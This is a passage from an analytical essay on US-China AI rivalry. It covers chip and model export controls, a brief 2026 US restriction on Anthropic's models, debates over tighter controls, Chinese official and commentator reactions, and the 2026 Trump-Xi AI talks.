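Chinese companies can get American models more easily than American chips because they can download the open-weight ones, though these are seldom the most capable. Even the AI Diffusion Rule controlled only closed weights, and the November 2026 rule abolished the export category for model weights. A government trying to keep a decisive capability to itself would have strengthened that category, because the capability is easiest to transfer as weights.

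US policy therefore excludes only China, its companies abroad, and a few countries that were unlikely to build advanced AI anyway. Nearly everyone else can get American AI if they accept US terms.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a short-lived restriction on all foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented, because earlier controls had not covered access to a model in this way. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to DW.

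Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", by which BIS tells a single company that a particular product now needs a licence. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler later told Congress there had been no interagency review and no need for one.

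The department soon allowed a release to selected partners, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The worry behind the controls was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

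From Beijing, the timing of three events in June could look suspicious, as if the US government were equipping its spies and soldiers with a new weapon while taking it away from everyone else. On 2 June Trump created a voluntary system for the government to examine new models before release. On 5 June he signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. A week later foreigners lost access to two of those models.

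The rest of the episode doesn't fit that interpretation. Ordinary Americans also lost access to the models, because Anthropic shut them down rather than separate its users by nationality. The restrictions ended in less than three weeks. Officials would probably not have let the models return to the world market if they had believed they controlled a decisive capability.

The letter gives a planner who regards American companies as the national AI programme an example of Washington stopping one of them in a day. But stopping a company is much easier than directing its work, and Lutnick did not tell Anthropic what to build, take its weights or assign its engineers to a government project. The government can withhold AI by forbidding sales, but it has not shown that it can direct research, as a programme to reach AGI first would require.

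Foreign customers learned that they could lose access to an American model overnight because of a letter they were not allowed to read. That risk gives other countries, including allies, a better reason to develop their own AI than anything in Trump's speeches.

### The case for tighter controls

*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which McGuire wrote before Trump's 2026 summit with Xi in Beijing, makes the fullest argument for going further. McGuire put China eight months behind the United States in AI and argued that Washington could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months by closing the loopholes. Chinese companies still buy, rent and smuggle American chips, and use American tools to make their own. McGuire estimated that China would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026, so it would struggle to replace what it lost.

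McGuire wants the larger lead partly for military and economic reasons and partly as leverage for a safety agreement. He thinks China will not accept limits on its AI while it believes it can catch up. When the two governments discussed AI safety in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. If China saw American AI as a profound threat and the gap as growing, it might accept strict limits on itself in return for "even modest constraints" on the United States. He compares this to the Cuban missile crisis, after which Washington and Moscow quickly agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

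McGuire would eventually have the United States accept constraints too, so this isn't an argument for monopoly. But the plan works only if China is afraid, so a Chinese official would be right to feel threatened by it. Fear might also drive China to compete harder instead of negotiating. After the missile crisis the Soviet Union did sign those two agreements, but it also began a huge missile build-up, and the superpowers did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviets had roughly caught up. China, too, might be more willing to negotiate once it has caught up.

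McGuire could reply that waiting for equality means helping a rival to threaten the United States. Critics on the right add that half-hearted controls are incoherent. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) argues that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes for China. But if winning means gaining market share, selling to a large market is consistent with that goal.

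### The case that controls fail or provoke

Chinese models trail American ones by less than the gap in computation would suggest, which is evidence that controls achieve less than one might expect. China's largest known training run of 2025 used about one thirty-third of the computation of America's. If leading training runs grow fourfold a year, China should be about two and a half years behind (4^2.5 = 32), but McGuire's own estimate is eight months.

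Chinese developers have therefore made up most of their disadvantage through methods such as more efficient training, published research and copying from American models. Some of these methods don't depend on chips, so chip controls will not stop them. McGuire answers that the controls have already slowed China materially, despite their gaps, and that Chinese companies and leaders call them the biggest constraint on the country's AI. Both claims can be true, because the controls may have delayed China by many months rather than by the years that its shortage of computation would suggest.

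Another objection is that the controls hurt American companies. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, the former congressman Tiahrt (2026) wanted the chip measures kept out of the defence bill to protect the American AI chip industry. Makers of chipmaking equipment have more to lose. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, whereas Nvidia has told investors to expect none, although it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in a recent quarter. A government that believed AGI was close would consider these losses small, but they would matter more to one that was sceptical about AGI.

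Export controls also antagonise China. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and its rare earth restrictions of 2025 had already shown that it could retaliate. If China's crash chip programme succeeds, the controls will have helped create the independent rival they were meant to prevent.

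Supporters of denial can answer that China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. It had a national investment fund for chips by 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its industrial plan in 2015. Selling to China has not made it less determined either, since Beijing discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's chips even when Washington allowed the sales. China seems likely to pursue independence under either policy. Controls probably make the effort both more urgent and harder, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

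### Whether a delay could become a monopoly

McGuire's estimate of eight months is close to that of the research group Epoch AI, which found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. By either estimate, the present controls delay China but have not prevented it from reaching each level of ability in turn.

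What a delay is worth depends on how fast AI improves. McGuire writes that models are doubling in capability every four months. At that pace, the leader would be ahead by:

- 4 times with a lead of eight months (two doublings);
- 23 times with a lead of 18 months (four and a half doublings);
- 64 times with a lead of 24 months (six doublings).

These numbers explain why a planner might accept an eight-month lag but be alarmed by a two-year one, though they aren't ratios of military power. A model that can do tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as good at finding submarines. The current gap is shorter than the one to three years that Leopold Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive, but the gap McGuire wants falls within that range.

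Delaying a rival creates a monopoly only if the leader uses the extra time to stop the rival from ever catching up. Eight months is too short to build and deploy missile defences or a new fleet, however good the designs. It might be long enough to sabotage Chinese laboratories through cyberattacks, because that requires no factories. Even two years might not be enough for the United States to disarm a nuclear power. Tighter controls could therefore at most give a later government time to try for a monopoly, and that government would still have to decide to attack.

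The US lead could also grow without further controls. If AI takes over more of AI research, whoever has more chips and better models may improve faster, and a lag of months could widen until China could not catch up. Export controls would then have helped produce a lasting advantage that none of the people who designed them had planned. This possibility, more than anything American officials have said, could turn an ordinary export control into a threat to China's survival.

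### What would tell the two apart

American policy should look different in several ways depending on whether its purpose is to delay China or to exclude it:

| Choice | If the aim is delay | If the aim is monopoly | Policy in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on chips | Rises as better chips appear | Stays fixed or falls | Rose in January; Congress is about to restrict it |
| Chipmaking machines | Controls on the newest only | Controls on all useful machines, parts and repairs | Moving towards wider controls |
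| Allies | Can buy the best chips and models | Depend on American permission, even for models | Mostly supplied, except in June |
| Model weights | Companies may publish them | Government custody of the best | No general control |
| Bargaining | Will trade controls for concessions | Will not trade them | Traded one in November 2025 |

Most of this is consistent with an aim of delaying rivals. The main exception is chipmaking machines, because officials under both Biden and Trump restricted them even while their policies on chips diverged. A country that is allowed to buy older chips but not to learn how to make its own still depends on the seller's willingness to sell.

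If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act in December 2026, its ban on Blackwell chips could lapse 18 months later, in mid-2028, when American companies will be using at least one newer generation. The government's decision then would be a clear test of its policy. Letting China buy Blackwells would mean the policy is to stay a few years ahead, whereas renewing the ban each time it expires would amount to permanent exclusion.

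## How Chinese officials and analysts read the American statements

In public, Chinese officials and commentators mostly accuse the United States of containing China or clinging to hegemony, and rarely of trying to be the only country with AGI. China's behaviour is consistent with this. It has worked most urgently on making its own chips, promoted its own plan for governing AI, and asked Washington for talks. There is no public sign of a Chinese crash programme to reach AGI. One of the angriest Chinese reactions was to a think-tank paper that discussed attacking Chinese data centres, an idea that was not government policy.

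### The Foreign Ministry's answers

Foreign journalists can question spokespeople for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on most weekdays. On 20 November 2024, the day after the commission called for a Manhattan Project-like programme, Lin Jian took questions on Pakistan, Taiwan, Brazil and Russian nuclear doctrine. The ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2024* (2024), does not mention the commission, though the ministry sometimes omits awkward exchanges from its transcripts. Hong Kong's government, which is under Beijing's authority, denounced the commission's report that day, but over its claims about Hong Kong.

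China Daily, a state newspaper, covered the report eight days later. In *US report on China slammed*, Xu and Yang (2024) mentioned the AGI proposal but gave more space to the commission's plan to revoke China's normal trade status. The Chinese scholar they quoted, Yang Nan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, spoke only about trade. The comment on AI came from an American academic, Anthony Moretti, who thought that the United States now treated almost all Chinese technology as a threat, leaving itself no areas for cooperation. Xu and Yang did not challenge the commission's evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, which Obsolete called "threadbare". They seem to have seen the report mainly as another attack on Chinese trade.

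China's foreign ministry responded directly but mildly to the AI Action Plan. On 24 July 2025, a day after the plan's release, an AFP reporter told ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun that it aimed to cement American dominance and asked for comment. According to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025* (2025), Guo replied that countries should develop AI openly and share its benefits. "Our emphasis should not be on confrontation and competition," he said. He did not mention dominance, hegemony or chips.

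Guo was much sharper about export controls and accusations. In January 2025, just after Biden's officials issued the AI Diffusion Rule, he promised "resolute actions" to protect Chinese companies, according to CGTN's *China to take action to safeguard interests against U.S. AI restrictions* (2025). In April 2026 he called American claims that China had taken intellectual property from AI laboratories "utterly groundless" and told Washington to stop its "technological coercion", the state broadcaster reported in *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026).

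So the ministry objected more strongly to a licensing rule than to a president's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. We would expect this if the domestic reading is right, since a government that discounts American speeches would save its protests for American rules. But Guo had other reasons to be gentle that July. China was about to host a large AI conference in Shanghai and wanted to look like the reasonable power, and the two governments were preparing for trade talks in Stockholm.

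China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also repeats itself. Before the 2025 conference, Guo said he hoped it would help make AI "a force for good, safety, and fairness", and the ministry used the same words when it took questions during the 2026 conference. Between those two statements, Trump created the Genesis Mission and approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to China. Because the ministry's wording didn't change, outsiders can learn very little from it about what officials thought of those decisions.

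The Chinese government began complaining of monopoly before Trump made dominance the official goal. In October 2023, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed "technological monopolies" and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. This was a year after the first sweeping American chip controls and 15 months before Executive Order 14179. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned the Shanghai conference, without naming the United States, that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

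These complaints are about access to technology that other countries own. In the chapter that contains its AGI proposal, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commission had made a similar complaint that China's "near monopoly on battery manufacturing" left American carmakers dependent on a rival. A government can resent that kind of monopoly without believing that the other side is seeking a decisive weapon.

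### State media and commentators

Global Times, a nationalist tabloid published under the Communist Party's main newspaper, is usually blunter than the ministry. Asia Times (2026) reported on a commentary about the AI race that Global Times ran on 26 July 2026. The commentary said that Washington had given up hope of a quick knockout and was instead trying to stretch the timeline and prolong its lead. It said the race would continue, but would move to narrower and harder-fought fronts as knocking China out became "less feasible".

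The writer was more suspicious of American intentions than Guo was, but fairly relaxed about American power. The writer assumed that the United States would have liked to exclude China, which is close to the monopoly reading, and believed that it had settled for delaying China because Chinese companies were doing so well. The writer noted that the American technology press had barely heard of Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI two years earlier, and that their models were now competing with those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

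"Stretching the timeline" describes American policy in 2026 quite accurately. Most of the chip controls delay China, and Chris McGuire wants tighter ones to lengthen the delay. But Global Times exists partly to keep its readers confident, so an editor who privately feared that the United States would soon have an unbeatable AI might well have published the same commentary.

Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province, was more suspicious. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Chen made several predictions, which Asia Times also reported:

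- The two governments would agree on no more than a few "toothless" clauses about managing risk.
- The United States would not compromise on export controls or access to technology.
- After the American midterm elections in early November, its strategy of "containing and suppressing" China would become more obvious.
- Washington would use the talks to push through global AI rules that locked other countries into permanent disadvantage.

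Chen's first three predictions held up reasonably well. The September summit produced a channel for discussing AI safety, and about two weeks after the elections a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. By early December Congress was close to tightening the chip controls again. The prediction about global rules failed because Trump opposed having any. That failure matters because the permanent disadvantage Chen predicted is the closest any of these commentators came to describing a monopoly bid. Still, someone determined to suspect Washington could explain either outcome, seeing American rules as a trap and opposition to rules as a refusal to accept limits.

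### Economists and scholars

Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, described something much more like ordinary business competition. At a World Economic Forum panel in June 2026, he said that China's advantage lay in having more factories, more kinds of industry and business owners who watched their costs, and "was never about building the largest model". He said that every extra percentage point of usable output adds to a factory's profit, and that the companies installing and maintaining AI systems would earn more than the companies that made the models. He thought American investors were betting that a handful of model companies would capture a vast market, while Chinese money was going into factories and specialised uses.

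If Zhu is right, Americans who race to AGI are mostly making a poor investment, and China need not panic about coming second. Some American strategists think almost the opposite. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a belief among planners that the first country to reach AGI will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". A Chinese planner who shared that belief would not be much reassured by Zhu's point about factories.

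Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy take a position between the two. In a paper, they accept that AI will have large military and geopolitical effects and that "no major power wants to fall behind". They argue that the worst risks, including AI-assisted hacking and biological research, can spread from one country to the rest, so the two governments should discuss safety when their leaders meet. On this view, both the American lead and badly controlled AI from any country are problems for China. Someone who thought the United States was about to seize a monopoly would be unlikely to give shared risks such priority.

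The paper also presents China as the country that has repeatedly been open to dialogue, which is also the government's position. Chinese scholars who publish on security in English are usually careful not to contradict it, though they may be franker in meetings. The Chinese participant who complained in Shanghai about the Action Plan's opening line gave an unscripted reaction of a kind that is seldom published. The complaint suggests that some people in China took the word "dominance" seriously enough to use it in their own policy arguments.

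### The Stokes paper

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, an American analyst, raised the possibility of stopping Chinese AGI by force. Stokes is the deputy director of the Indo-Pacific programme at CNAS and a former national security staffer in the Obama administration. His paper *Superpowers and AGI* assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and examines how it would change the rivalry between the United States and China.

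Stokes wanted the American government to hold an exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China got it first. He wanted officials to consider options including diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that trained or ran a Chinese AGI. The strikes might come before the system was finished. On 3 September he told an online audience that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need.

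None of this is government policy. Stokes and CNAS are outside government, and there is no public sign that the Trump administration has adopted the idea. Stokes also acknowledged that strikes could start a general war.

Stokes's own analysis gives some reasons not to attack. According to CNAS, AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance. A country with AGI would need to find tasks that it could do better or more cheaply than the alternatives, and this might sometimes be unworkable. If so, it is hard to see why the United States should risk nuclear war to stop China from building AGI first. The paper also says that AGI might arrive gradually and out of sight, which would leave a president with no clear moment to act. Stokes could reply that an exercise is the right place to discover that strikes are a bad option.

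Newspapers focused more on the proposed military strikes than on the exercise. An American headline, in Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, was almost as blunt as the Chinese ones. Guancha, a nationalist Chinese news site, called the idea "utterly reckless", quoting the American arms analyst William Hartung, who had warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. A reposted version of the commentary acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government. But it argued that discussing strikes so openly makes the atmosphere more hostile, and that competition in technology is no reason for war.

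The next day Kankan News, a Shanghai video service, interviewed Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute under a headline that attributed the talk of attacks to America's growing desperation. Global Times took the same line in July. Both outlets treated American aggression as a sign that China is catching up.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times with a huge online following, drew the most alarming conclusions. He warned readers not to dismiss Stokes as a lone eccentric, because people move back and forth between American think tanks and government, and Stokes might hold office again. Hu thought Stokes spoke for a circle that would do anything to preserve American hegemony, and that would rely more on the armed forces as the country's economic and technological lead shrank.

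Hu did not predict an attack. He said that nobody could rule one out if three conditions held:

- Other kinds of pressure had failed to stop China from overtaking the United States in more and more fields.
- Washington believed that it could destroy the data centres.
- Washington also believed that China would not strike back.

China had the most influence over the third condition, so Hu proposed making retaliation certain. He wanted China to treat a strike as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American bases and data centres in the region, then targets in the United States, using long-range missiles with conventional warheads. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as soon as possible, and sooner than the Pentagon expected.

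The exchange is a small example of the security dilemma. Stokes, an American, proposed preparing for a dangerous Chinese breakthrough, and within ten days Hu, a prominent Chinese commentator, was proposing missile attacks on the United States. But Hu admitted that he had often called for more warheads before, so Stokes gave him an occasion to restate his hawkish views. Hu was also trying to deter people like Stokes, which gave him reason to sound fierce. He stressed that he was writing as a private citizen and that officials in neither country discuss such scenarios in public.

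Hu comes closer than most to accusing the United States of seeking a monopoly, because he thinks it might use force to keep others from passing it. As evidence, he cited American military action that had changed Venezuela's policy towards China, and pressure on Panama over ports run by a Hong Kong company. He cited nothing American leaders had said about AI and did not mention the commission, the Action Plan or the Genesis Mission, so even this very hostile reading relied little on the language of dominance.

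The main public statements compare as follows:

| Date | Speaker | Position | Responding to | Reading of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Guo Jiakun | Foreign Ministry | AI export limits | Unfair restriction of Chinese companies |
| July 2025 | Guo Jiakun | Foreign Ministry | AI Action Plan | Too much confrontation and competition |
| April 2026 | Guo Jiakun | Foreign Ministry | Claims of copying | Coercion |
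| June 2026 | Zhu Min | Former central banker | No single statement | Ordinary competition |
| July 2026 | Global Times | State media | The AI race | Delay, now that a knockout is less feasible |
| Summer 2026 | Chen Xia | Columnist | Planned AI talks | Containment |
| September 2026 | Hu Xijin | Retired editor | The Stokes paper | Hegemony, by force if necessary |

### Plans, partners and chips

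China released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) on 26 July 2025, three days after the American Action Plan. Chinese officials can hardly have written it in three days, so it was probably not a reply, though the timing made it look like one. China had also already planned the Shanghai conference and invited representatives of more than 40 countries and international organisations.

The Chinese plan calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity", while the American plan offers an alliance to countries that adopt American export controls. In *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column for the state news agency Xinhua, Liang (2025) counted six principles and 13 actions in the Chinese plan and said they reflected broad international consensus. China also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, as Guo explained in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson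 Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025* (2025). At the following year's conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South.

A country that is behind in a technology has good reasons to call it a public good. Open sharing helps the country catch up, and having many partners would make it harder for the leader to shut it out. China would want both whether it feared an American monopoly or just wanted its own companies to set the standards in Africa and South-East Asia. Its diplomacy is therefore an easy and sensible precaution, but poor evidence of how much Beijing fears a monopoly.

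China's handling of American chips is more informative. In May 2026, five months after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, the company had reportedly shipped none. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* attributes this to the Communist Party's own restrictions on purchases. Some companies later received modest numbers.

By holding back on H200 purchases, Chinese leaders gave up computing power now for a stronger domestic industry later, which suggests that they expected to have time to build it. If they had believed that the United States was a year or two from an AGI that would leave China permanently at its mercy, they would have had a powerful reason to buy every H200 they could get, since no Huawei chip was going to close the gap in time. Their choice is better evidence of their beliefs than a press conference because it required a real sacrifice.

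The restrictions may have other explanations. Chinese officials may have feared that the chips could be secretly tracked or disabled, or that Washington would cut off supplies once Chinese companies relied on them. Until the American rule of November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad, so China lost less by refusing the H200. Leaders may also have misjudged how fast AI is moving. But none of these explanations makes the restrictions look like the behaviour of a government that expects to lose everything within two years.

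The chip industry is where China has something like a Manhattan Project, as Kyle Chan told Congress. Beyond that, its behaviour matches some beliefs about the United States much better than others:

| If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was | They would probably | What China has done |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking the largest market | Promote their own companies, partners and standards | All of these |
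| Trying to delay China | Build domestic chips, and rent, smuggle or copy in the meantime | The state backs domestic chips, and companies have done the rest |
| Close to an AGI monopoly | Take every available chip, concentrate them in one secret project and stop publishing models | Restricted chip purchases; companies still publish many models; no public sign of a single project |

The absence of an AGI project could also reflect a shortage of advanced chips. China has so few that concentrating them in one project would leave too few for the factories and hospitals where its leaders want to use AI. Beijing might fear an American monopoly and still decide that it needs more chips first, in which case its chip programme would be the first stage of a race to AGI. CNAS's finding that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing makes this possibility harder to dismiss than it was in 2024.

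### The meetings of May and September 2026

Ten days before meeting Xi in Beijing, Trump said he would remind him that the United States was leading in AI (Renshaw 2026, *Trump calls Xi meeting important trip, says US leads in AI*). AI was a small part of the meeting on 14 May. CSIS reports that Trump afterwards mentioned little about AI except collaboration on safety standards. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had not discussed chip controls, even though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had joined the trip at the last minute.

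China then announced that the two governments would begin a dialogue on AI. Washington made no similar announcement at the time. China evidently wanted the world to know about the talks, which fits its claim to be the responsible power and gives it a way to bring up the chip controls.

Trump also gave a rare account of what Xi had said in private. Asked whether he had raised cyberattacks, Trump replied that Xi had talked about attacks "that we did in China", and added, "what they do, we do too". If this account is right, Xi was complaining about past American hacking rather than what an American AGI might do. This is only one secondhand remark from a long meeting, but the complaint was about a real danger, which was growing because AI was making hacking much easier.

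In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) argued that the talks had a better chance than the failed ones of 2024. Since then, the Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Its results were similar to Anthropic's, according to Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Singer proposed that the two governments compare testing methods without revealing how they get dangerous information out of their models. He opposed trading chips for safety promises.

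Chen Xia named access to technology and looser export controls as the issues China truly cares about. If Chinese officials share this view, their speeches about safety are partly a way to get Americans to negotiate. The speeches can still be sincere, because a government can both fear dangerous AI and want more chips.

On 21 July Reuters reported that the two governments were planning official AI talks, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the US side. Trump confirmed the plan two days later, and said of the AI race that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win". Bessent reportedly thought the talks were possible because the United States was in the lead.

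When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If Xi did agree, he can hardly have thought the new term announced an American bid for supremacy, and his officials at least had a chance to learn what Trump meant by it. But this is the White House's account, and Xi may have let the term pass out of politeness.

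Two days later Trump explained why he didn't want to go further. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a repost of an Al Jazeera article. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He said people who wanted to slow AI were trying to stop American progress. On 2 October a headline in Malaysia's The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), noted that he took this position despite the progress at the summit.

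The agreement and the refusal can be consistent. "Integrate" may have meant only joint development, and two countries can warn each other about dangerous accidents without combining their research, as Washington and Moscow did with their Cold War hotline. Refusing to share technology with a rival is also normal for a country that only wants to lead. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that some analysts saw AI as a risk to both countries but thought competition still loomed.

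Trump's reasoning may worry Beijing more than his decision. If the leading country has no reason to open up, China can expect real cooperation only after it has caught up, so it has an incentive to race. Bessent's reported view gives China the same incentive, because it treats the American lead as what makes talks possible, and Washington would therefore have to protect that lead to keep talking. McGuire's plan to frighten China into an agreement has the same problem.

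The leaders met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that could control AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes their positions similarly. The American rule against renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies took effect the same day. Chinese officials could have concluded from the rule that the United States was still trying to hold China back, whatever Trump said in Shenzhen.

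### Public statements and private fears

Guo was addressing governments that China hoped to win over, Global Times was reassuring Chinese readers, and Hu was trying to frighten American hawks. The Foreign Ministry would probably have avoided the word "monopoly" in July 2025 even if its own analysts were using it, because an alarmed answer would have spoiled the welcome in Shanghai. A government that feared a monopoly might also keep quiet to hide how far behind it felt.

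The sample is also small. English-language journalists tend to pick the most quotable Chinese commentators, and a columnist in Shandong may have no influence on policy. None of the reactions described here was to the Genesis Mission, so they can't show whether anyone in Beijing took its comparison with the Manhattan Project literally.

The Soviet response to the original Manhattan Project shows how misleading public calm can be. In September 1946 Joseph Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide wars. He had already ordered a crash programme to build one, within weeks of Hiroshima. Americans who judged his fears by his interviews would have underestimated them until the Soviet test of August 1949. China would find it much harder to hide the data centres for an AGI programme, but it could keep the decision to begin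 one secret for some time.
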